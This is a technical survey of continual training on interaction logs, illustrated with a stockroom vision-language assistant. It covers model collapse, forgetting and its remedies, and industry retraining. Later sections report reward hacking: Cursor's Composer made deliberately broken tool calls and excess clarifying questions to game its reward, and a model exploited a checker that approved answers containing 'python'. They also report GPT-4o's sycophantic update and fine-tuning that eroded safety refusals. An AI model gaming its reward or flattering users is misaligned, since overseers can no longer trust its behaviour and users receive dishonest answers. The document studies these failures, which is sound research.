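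where $p_t(k)$ is its current share and $a_k$ its approval rate. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75% after the first update, because most of the obvious errors disappear. It then falls to 73%, 68%, 61%, 54% and 47% over the next five updates as the outdated counts displace the right ones. Real training doesn't copy the mix this exactly, but the example shows how the same filter can cause both the early gain and the later loss.

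Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression. Their model generates data, a verifier filters the data, and the next version trains on what remains. If $\theta_k$ stands for the model's parameters after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ for the values that the verifier considers most likely, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \varepsilon_k, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

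The term $\varepsilon_k$ is sampling noise, which vanishes as the number of examples per round grows. Since $\rho$ is below 1, the distance between the model and the verifier's estimate of the truth shrinks every round. Early rounds can bring the model closer to the truth by removing random errors, but the model eventually takes on any bias in the verifier, and a stricter filter only makes this happen sooner. Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small image generator, which improved with a strong filter but soon stalled or got worse with weak ones.

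Zhou and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect a single update. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied the share that passed every test. An entirely correct set raised the share of problems the model solved by 7.4 percentage points, a half-correct set by 3.6 and a quarter-correct set by 1.9. The benefit was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs. Even mostly wrong data caused no collapse, perhaps because every set also included correct reference solutions. Replaying a fixed set of checked examples might protect a stockroom assistant in the same way.

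In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, most of which used reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the type of error can matter more than its frequency. In one study, a model trained with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct verdicts. In another, the checker wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and solved 0.6% of its tasks, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A worker's occasional slip is more like the reversed verdicts, while approval for every confident answer is more like the "python" error, because the model can learn to sound confident.

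### Repeated training on a model's own output

The model itself wrote almost every example in these loops. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when successive models train on earlier models' output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates one cause with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, and somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. A stockroom assistant could lose its answers about rare containers in the same way.

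Training only on the previous version's output is an extreme case. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which mixing in clean data reduces the damage. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the objection that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. Training on interaction logs is less extreme, since users ask new questions and sometimes supply the right answer.

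In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens a model's existing tendencies. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new version on its predecessor's answers. The traits usually stayed the same or faded when every round restarted from the original model and used supervised fine-tuning. They often grew when the weights carried over between rounds and the model was trained with DPO to prefer its own recent answers. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this, which is a reason to restart when training on preferences.

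A difference in training complicates Kongsilp's comparison of judges. Kongsilp carried the adapter over every night. With every judge except the true outcome, the model could retry rejected attempts, and it then trained with DPO to prefer successful retries to the original failures. The true outcome's advantage may therefore come partly from the absence of this training. Runs with the same training method for every judge would show whether it does.

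Accurate labels don't guarantee stability under reinforcement learning. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code and checked its programs with automatic tests. In one long run, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs repeatedly showed the same rise and fall. Stopping soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version raised the average final score from 11.8% to 22.2%, though Lin used this rule in only three runs.

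Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, had better results with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds on its own solutions to planning puzzles. A program checked every solution, and they kept the shortest correct one for each puzzle from all earlier rounds. The number of puzzles solved nearly tripled in two domains and grew fivefold in a third. The model was trained on the same puzzles used to measure its progress, so some of the gain may be memorisation. Gains can also shrink quickly even with an exact checker. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the improvement on easy tasks fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

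Without outside checks, a model may stop improving early. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds in which it wrote its own mathematics questions and treated its most common answer to each as correct. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. To measure how much was new in each round, they trained a small separate model on the previous round's text and tested how well it predicted the current round's. There was almost no new material by round 3. A model used in a stockroom would run out of new material less quickly because its questions come from workers and new deliveries.

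A limited number of outside labels can help if they go to the right cases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A stockroom with little time for checking could first check new packaging and cartons that have drawn conflicting answers.

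*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) reports the only experiment in this section on a vision-language model. The researchers had BLIP-2 write captions for 1,000 photographs, trained all its weights on those captions, and repeated the process for ten rounds without filtering or user feedback. An automatic score for how well captions matched their images rose until round 3, and a measure of similarity to human captions rose until round 5. Both then declined. Text models usually lose vocabulary as they collapse, but BLIP-2 used more varied words while its captions became less fluent. It still described the main objects fairly well, so an acceptance test that checks only whether captions name the right object could miss the early damage.

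## Forgetting experiments on multimodal models

BLIP-2 deteriorated because it trained on its own mistakes, but a model can also lose other abilities when it trains on correct labels. A VLM that trains only on stockroom photographs can get worse at reading charts or describing a street, because it uses the same weights for all these tasks and the new training does nothing to preserve the old skills. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting and have studied it extensively in models that take images.

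One training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new examples and $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on an old task then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the old task's gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on the new task also helps the old one. If they conflict, the old loss rises. In a model with only two weights, suppose $g_{\text{old}}$ is (2, 1), $g_{\text{new}}$ is (−1, 1) and $\eta$ is 0.1. The product of the gradients is −1, so the step adds about 0.1 to the old loss. Ordinary fine-tuning never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so such damage can build up over thousands of steps.

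### Measuring the loss

In the standard experiment, researchers train a model on several tasks in sequence and, after each one, retest it on every task so far. If $a_{t,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the two usual measures are

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

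| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 85 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 62 | 78 | 88 |

In this example, the final average is (62 + 78 + 88) / 3 = 76. Task 1 lost 18 points and task 2 lost 7, so backward transfer is −25 / 2 = −12.5. The score of 70 in the middle of the table affects neither result.

Backward transfer means little without average accuracy, because a model that never learns anything has nothing to forget. A model that scored 50 on every task throughout would have a backward transfer of zero, which indicates no forgetting.

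### How much VLMs forget

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks in sequence, including school science, geometry and pathology images. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, and the average loss across tasks was 10.4 points. That average compares each task's final score with its best score and includes the last task, which no later training could have damaged. The same convention would change the result of the worked example above from −12.5 to −8.3, so forgetting figures from different papers are hard to compare.

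The model also got worse at skills that none of the seven tasks covered. Its score fell from 52.1% to 40.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and from 47.5% to 30.6% on the text-only MMLU-Pro. An acceptance test built entirely from the stockroom's own log would miss this kind of loss.

Some lost abilities come back, though the recovery may not last. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual-NExT*, trained LoRA adapters on six tasks in sequence for SEED-X, a model that can produce images as well as text. SEED-X answered 59.7% of general questions about photographs correctly after training on them, but only 20.1% two tasks later, just after training on image generation. Its score rose to 50.3% after the next task, answering questions about book covers, without retraining on any of the old photograph questions. After two more tasks, the score fell to 18.4%.

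Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, observed a similar rebound when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on eight tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, scores on earlier tasks were down by an average of 9.1 points after the sixth task, 39.4 after the seventh (mathematics and logic) and 10.5 after the eighth (operating a graphical interface). Much of the old ability must have survived in the weights while the model failed to use it. Because of these rebounds, a benchmark's final figure depends heavily on which task comes last.

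### Right content in the wrong format

Some of the apparent forgetting in these tests is a change in how the model answers. In *CRAM*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote one set of questions about scientific figures in four formats: choosing a letter, writing out the chosen option, giving a short answer, and answering yes or no. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one format and tested it on the others, adjusting each prompt to its format. Accuracy dropped sharply on the other three, although many of the answers marked wrong had the right content.

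After training on other formats, the model had the most trouble with strict ones. It often stopped answering with a single letter or a plain yes or no, while its short answers held up better. Training on different pictures did much less harm. When Tang and colleagues trained the model to caption one collection of photographs, it also got better at captioning a different collection in the same format.

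Qiao and colleagues found that SEED-X lost 20.4 points on average, 9.1 from failing to follow the instruction and 11.1 from giving false content in the right form. They counted answers with both faults as instruction failures, so format alone explains somewhat less than half of the loss. The stockroom's acceptance test should score content and format separately, because a worker can still use "The carton holds 24 rolls" when the expected answer is "24".

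Training on bare answers can also weaken reasoning. Before training, Lai and colleagues' model solved 37.7% of the geometry problems. After supervised fine-tuning on all seven tasks, including geometry, it solved 18.1%. Reinforcement training gave 38.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning and 23.8% when it didn't, so the missing reasoning probably did more harm than the training method. Corrections in a stockroom log are mostly bare answers.

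### Right answers that no longer depend on the picture

A model can also keep giving the right answer while it stops using the right evidence. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, tested for this by hiding one part of the input at a time, such as regions of the image, words of the question or the labels on a chart. The more the model's output changes when part $m$ is hidden, the more the model relies on that part. If $\Delta_m$ is the size of the change and $\tau$ is a constant, the model's relative reliance on part $m$ is

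$$r_m = \frac{e^{\Delta_m/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\Delta_n/\tau}}$$

Suppose hiding the printed count on a carton changes the stockroom assistant's output by 2, and hiding the question changes it by 1. With $\tau$ equal to 1, the reliance is 0.73 on the printed count and 0.27 on the question. After an update full of 24-roll cartons, the changes might be 0.5 and 1.5, which reverses the two shares. The assistant still answers "24" correctly for these cartons, but it now relies mostly on the question and will probably answer "24" for the next carton that holds 36.

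Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B often changed which evidence it relied on between versions. Training each new version to match the previous version's word probabilities, a common safeguard, reduced the average drop on old tests from 3.4 to 1.8 points. But in 64.7% of the comparisons where accuracy had held up, the model's reliance on different sources of evidence had changed considerably. The main source had switched for 35.9% of the answers that stayed correct in these comparisons.

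Their remedy, RCL, adds three terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reliance}} + \lambda_3 \lVert \phi - \phi^- \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the answers close to those of the previous version, the third does the same for the reliance shares, and the last limits how far the adapter weights $\phi$ move from their previous values $\phi^-$. RCL reduced the share of hidden shifts from 64.7% to 10.8%. Training took 1.56 times as much computation, but running the model took no more than before.

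RCL preserves the previous version's habits, good or bad. For example, if a supplier moves the count to a different side of the carton, the assistant should rely on something new. The diagnostic test is useful even without the remedy. Before releasing an update, the staff could cover the printed count in a few dozen test photographs and check that the assistant's confidence drops.

### Replay and restarting

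With replay, each training step follows a mixture of $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$. Restarting from the original model and training on all accumulated data goes further by including every task's data in full. Experiments usually represent this approach with joint training, a single run on all tasks together.

The table shows final average accuracy. The results for CoIN, COAST and MCITlib come from Chen and colleagues, those for UCIT and TriGap from Tang and colleagues, those for Qwen from Lai and colleagues, and those for SEED-X from Qiao and colleagues.

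| Tasks and model | In sequence | In sequence with replay | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.7% | 42.9% | – |
| COAST, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.3% | 31.6% | 52.6% |
| MCITlib, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| UCIT, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.9% | 61.2% | – |
| TriGap, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.2% | 39.1% | – |
| Three tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.5% | 69.9% | – |
| Seven tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0% | – | 62.9% |
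| Six tasks, SEED-X | 42.2% | – | 53.3% |

Replay's effect ranges from a 23-point gain on UCIT to a slight loss on the three Qwen tasks. On the Qwen tasks, replay at a ratio of 25% cut forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but the model's final average was lower because it scored worse on the newest task. TriGap shows a similar trade-off. Replay raised accuracy on scanned documents from 23.3% to 34.0% but lowered it on flood photographs from 80.3% to 73.8%.

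For the stockroom assistant, making old examples a quarter of the training mix would mean adding about 333 of them to 1,000 new events. This would take little storage or computation. Choosing the examples takes more care, because replay mainly protects the abilities those examples exercise. If the assistant should still be able to read charts, the mix needs some charts, which have to come from outside the log.

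Joint training beat plain sequential training by 8 to 22 points in all four comparisons, which supports restarting. But it did not prevent the loss of general knowledge. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 33.2% after joint training and to 30.6% after sequential training, though joint training preserved more of the MMMU score. A stockroom that restarts every time would still need general examples in its training data.

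The other reservation is that these experiments ran joint training once, at the end, instead of restarting after every task. Scanford did restart from the original model at each update, but had no version with continued training for comparison. So there is still no direct comparison of the two designs over a series of real updates. Restarting also takes more computation as the log grows. After seven updates, about a year in the stockroom, restarting would have meant processing 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 7,000 = 28,000 events, compared with 7,000 for continued training. Four times the computation is manageable at this size, but would matter to a service with millions of users.

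### Limiting which weights change

Detaching a LoRA adapter restores the original model, but the model can perform much worse on old tasks while the adapter is attached. On the CoIN benchmark, plain sequential LoRA had a backward transfer of −32.6. A low rank restricts the form of the change to each weight matrix, but doesn't prevent that change from interfering with old tasks.

How much a model forgets during LoRA training may also depend on how familiar the new data look. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the VLM Gemma-3-12B into a robot controller called VLM2VLA. Many robot models encode movements as rarely used tokens. Hancock and colleagues instead described movements in ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", to which the model assigned a much higher probability even before training. After LoRA training, it kept over 85% of its original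 performance on tests of image understanding. OpenVLA, an earlier robot model trained with full fine-tuning and special tokens, scored zero on most of the same tests. These zeros suggest that OpenVLA no longer wrote usable answers, so they are weak evidence of how much knowledge it had lost.

In a control run with rarely used tokens and the same LoRA training, Gemma did about as well on the image tests, so the rewriting was not the main reason for the retention. The wording made a difference when the robot had to apply old knowledge to a new task. Asked to pick up the object above a picture of a cartoon character, it succeeded in 60% of attempts with plain language and 30% with special tokens. But plain language was slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds per round of movement commands. For the stockroom, the equivalent would be to store a correction as a sentence in the assistant's usual style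 instead of a bare "24". This would take almost no extra work and should also reduce the format problem.

Other methods choose which weights to protect. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, first ran about 200 examples of old tasks through LLaVA-v1.5-7B and recorded how active each output channel was. A channel is one row of a weight matrix. If $a_{i,k}$ is the overall activity of channel $k$ on example $i$, its importance is

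$$s_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{a_{i,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k'} a_{i,k'}^2}}$$

where $B$ is the number of examples. Dividing by the total activity keeps one unusually strong example from dominating. AWARe freezes the 30% of channels with the highest scores and trains the rest, but only in the projector and parts of the attention layers. All other weights stay fixed.

After training on questions about diagrams, the AWARe model kept 98.4% of its performance on four older tests, compared with 73.3% for LoRA and almost nothing for full fine-tuning. It also learned the new task better than either. Harsh training settings probably caused the collapse under full fine-tuning, since Lai and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model kept far more of its abilities after seven tasks.

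The choice of channels mattered. Freezing a random 30% preserved much less of the old performance, while freezing only the most active 1% retained 95.6% of it. Freezing 90% left too few trainable channels to learn the new task well, and accuracy on it dropped from 86.9% to 54.6%. When the old training data were unavailable, measuring activity on general questions from MMMU worked nearly as well, retaining 97.4% of the old performance. Over a sequence of five tasks, AWARe finished with an average of 62.1%, compared with 53.0% for LoRA and 60.3% for the best competing method.

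AWARe's measurement step takes little compute, but each version changes about 17.5% of the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is roughly 1.2 billion numbers to store, many times the size of a typical LoRA adapter. Keeping every deployed version for a possible rollback would therefore take more space than keeping LoRA adapters.

### Separate adapters

Another remedy gives each kind of task its own adapter and freezes it after training. A router then decides which adapters to use for each question. CRAM does this in two steps. It compares the wording of the instruction with groups it has seen before, which keeps conflicting answer formats apart. Within the group, it gives more weight to adapters whose training images resemble the current one:

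$$\rho_k = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \xi - w_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a vector representing the image, $w_k$ is the learned centre of adapter $k$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. When a new task arrives, CRAM briefly trains a temporary adapter and keeps only the directions of change that older adapters in the group don't already cover.

CRAM ended with 74.7% accuracy on UCIT, compared with 61.2% for replay and 37.9% for a single LoRA adapter. On TriGap, CRAM scored 47.8%, replay 39.1% and the single adapter 37.2%. Grouping by instruction contributed most, reaching 66.4% on UCIT compared with 53.3% for a set of adapters of the same average size. This is consistent with the finding that format conflicts cause much of the forgetting.

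*On Demand, Not Uniformity* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds adapters only at layers where no existing adapter suits the input. It tests 1% of the new data to find these layers, then adds at most two adapters to each. The system scored 69.6% on UCIT, compared with 48.1% for plain LoRA fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues had measured 37.9% for plain LoRA on the same benchmark, about 10 points lower, so ranking methods across the two papers is unreliable.

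Each new adapter takes up storage, and much of what is stored is redundant. Hu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *CoPre-MoE*, replaced some of a task's adapters with similar ones from other tasks and kept roughly 90% to 100% of the performance. Their method merges overlapping adapters and compresses the others, which cuts adapter parameters by over 68% compared with an earlier design. The storage would hardly matter for a stockroom with seven updates a year, but it would for a company that updates every night.

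Changed facts are a bigger problem for the stockroom. If one adapter learned that a carton holds 12 rolls and a later one learned that it holds 24, the same photograph and question match both adapters. Freezing the older adapter also preserves its outdated answer. Separate adapters work better for separate skills, such as reading labels and judging damage, than for successive batches of similar events.

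### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards a stored answer even if it would never have written that answer itself. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model write several answers and rewards the good ones. In GRPO, a widely used version, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Suppose the stockroom assistant writes eight answers about the tape carton and two of them are "24". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers with a weight of 1.73 and lowers that of the others with a weight of −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the example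 has no effect.

In Lai and colleagues' seven-task experiment, GRPO lost 2.3 points to forgetting, compared with 10.4 for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with a higher average score (60.0% versus 54.0%). GRPO also raised the model's MMMU score from 52.1% to 54.2%. They attribute these results to GRPO leaving the weights unchanged when an example offers nothing to learn from. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made training unstable but hardly changed the final average.

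The comparison was not entirely even, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's. GRPO also learned some new material less well, reaching 41.3% on pathology images, compared with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues' results are less favourable to reinforcement learning. Their eight tasks differed more from one another, and the three standard reinforcement learning methods lost 6.0, 6.5 and 12.7 points, compared with 10.5 for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning still had the highest final average, 60.1% against 53.0% to 56.1% for the reinforcement learning methods, because it had initially learned more from each task.

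Their own method, RAPO, estimates how risky each example is and reduces its influence accordingly:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25\,R_{\text{var}}(x) + 0.25\,R_{\text{sens}}(x)}$$

$R_{\text{var}}$ measures how much the weights $A_i$ vary within a group of answers. $R_{\text{sens}}$ is larger when the model's word probabilities could easily shift. RAPO also draws most of each batch from low-risk examples. It reduced forgetting to 1.3 points and ended at 59.4%, just below supervised fine-tuning.

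How much a model forgets may depend more on the source of the training answers than on the algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on answers generated during reinforcement training preserved old knowledge better and still learned quickly. Training on the on-policy answers in an interaction log should likewise disturb the weights less than training on text from a person or another model.

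Reinforcement learning would help least with corrections to changed facts, which are the stockroom's most important events. An assistant that has learned "12" may never write "24" in eight attempts, in which case GRPO would get no training signal from the correction. GRPO also needs a reliable reference answer to score each attempt, and most logged exchanges lack one. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections, with replay to limit forgetting, is more practical.

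### Loss of safety behaviour

Later training can also weaken a model's learned refusal of dangerous requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting. In its experiments on two text models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment or programming data made attempts to obtain harmful answers succeed more often. Adding harmful examples to the data weakened refusal further.

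*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio data also weakened the safety of audio models, by an amount that depended on the design of the audio encoder. It cites work that attributes VLMs' loss of safety mainly to a habit of compliance learned from multimodal instruction data. A stockroom log could teach the same habit, since nearly every approved event shows the assistant doing what the worker asked.

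Later training on harmless data may not repair the damage from training on harmful data. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) trained a VLM on harmful data and then on harmless data. In one example, the model invented a description unrelated to the picture after the harmful training, and an automatic judge gave it a misalignment score of 95. After the harmless training, its answer was still judgmental and stereotyped, and scored 55.

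The stockroom's acceptance test should therefore include requests the assistant ought to refuse, some with photographs. For example, a worker might photograph two cleaning products and ask how to make a toxic gas from them. Replaying examples of appropriate refusals is a sensible precaution, since ordinary work will rarely add any to the log.

### How a real log differs from a task sequence

Benchmarks present tasks in separate blocks, often with 10,000 or more examples each, and usually don't return to a subject. A stockroom handles tape, paper and medicines in the same week, and most of them appear again in the next batch. This repetition acts as replay with no extra work. The rebound in SEED-X suggests that even training on related topics can help, so forgetting of common products should be milder than in the benchmarks. Seasonal goods that disappear from the log for six months are closer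 to the benchmark case.

Abilities that never appear in the log get no such protection, so the losses on MMMU and MMLU-Pro are a better guide to the risk for a deployed assistant than the losses between tasks. A log from one assistant has a fairly uniform answer format, which should reduce conflicts between batches but could make the assistant answer every question the way it answers stockroom questions.

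Benchmarks also depend on old answers staying correct. Suppose 10 of 100 old test questions concern cartons whose contents have since changed. A model that answered all 100 correctly for the current contents would score 90% against the old answers, and the other 10% would look like forgetting. A more realistic experiment would train a model on a dated log in its original order, update the test answers as the facts change, and measure how accuracy on each topic varies with the time since that topic last appeared in the log.

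## What companies report from updating products on user feedback

Companies with millions of users already retrain models on live traffic, on a larger scale than any academic trial. They evaluate new versions with A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare how the two groups behave. The most detailed accounts are about a coding tool and text chatbots, so they are more useful for choosing a feedback signal than for understanding how a VLM learns from images.

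### A coding model with a new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. It first ran a fast update loop on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

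$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The steps, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, are:

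1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Automatic tests, including the company's own CursorBench, check for significant losses.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this fast mainly to keep the data on-policy, because reinforcement learning estimates each change to the weights from the current model's own behaviour. Older data also increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping. For example, if users liked longer explanations last week, training on last week's log might make explanations even longer when they are already tedious.

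Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches. A stockroom with 20 usable reactions a day can't supply batches that large. Supervised fine-tuning on corrections depends less on fresh data, because "24" is still the right answer for the carton no matter which version of the assistant got it wrong.

Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't explain why latency fell.

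Only a very large service can measure gains this small. If 10% of messages express dissatisfaction and the 3.13% is a relative fall, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 140,000 messages for each version. At 200 questions a day, the stockroom would take almost four years to collect enough messages for both versions.

### Two ways to game the reward

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward in a way the developers did not intend. Composer's first hack involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

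Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so Composer does better by making a broken tool call, which gets 0. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. A reward of zero for doing nothing works well in Tab, since programmers don't need a suggestion at every keystroke, but Composer's users have asked for something, and the same reward encourages it to give up when it is likely to fail.

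The second hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more of them was never a disadvantage. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less, so Cursor changed the reward to stabilise how often it made edits. Cursor has not published the new formula or explained how it discovered the broken calls.

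Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users, because people with work to do will object to a model that cheats, while in a simulated test the cheating just raises the score. But this works only if the reward captures what users want. In the second case, the number of edits revealed a problem that did not show up in the reward.

A stockroom assistant could learn a similar habit from its requests for clearer photographs. If a worker sends a second photograph without complaint, a feedback decoder that treats moving on as approval will mark the assistant's request as a success. After several updates, the assistant might ask for another photograph of every difficult carton. The staff should therefore track how often it answers directly as well as how often workers approve.

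### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favored pleasing users over being honest or useful. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepares such updates. It fine-tunes a model on good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The candidate model then goes through automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

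The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users of this version were also more likely to return every day.

Some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it prolonged conversations and validated the user too readily. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because user results were positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

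The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March that had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

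### How several small changes can add up

OpenAI's early explanation was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, training favours the flattering answer when

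$$0.5(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.375. A new approval signal with a weight of 0.2 would leave the honest answer ahead. So would a second one tested separately. Adding both raises the total weight to 0.4, and flattery wins. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but the example shows why a combined update needs its own acceptance test even if every part has already passed one.

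In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, as well as from their votes. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

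In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its later account, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence, to try some versions with volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

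OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust the tone.

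### Experiments with hearts and engagement

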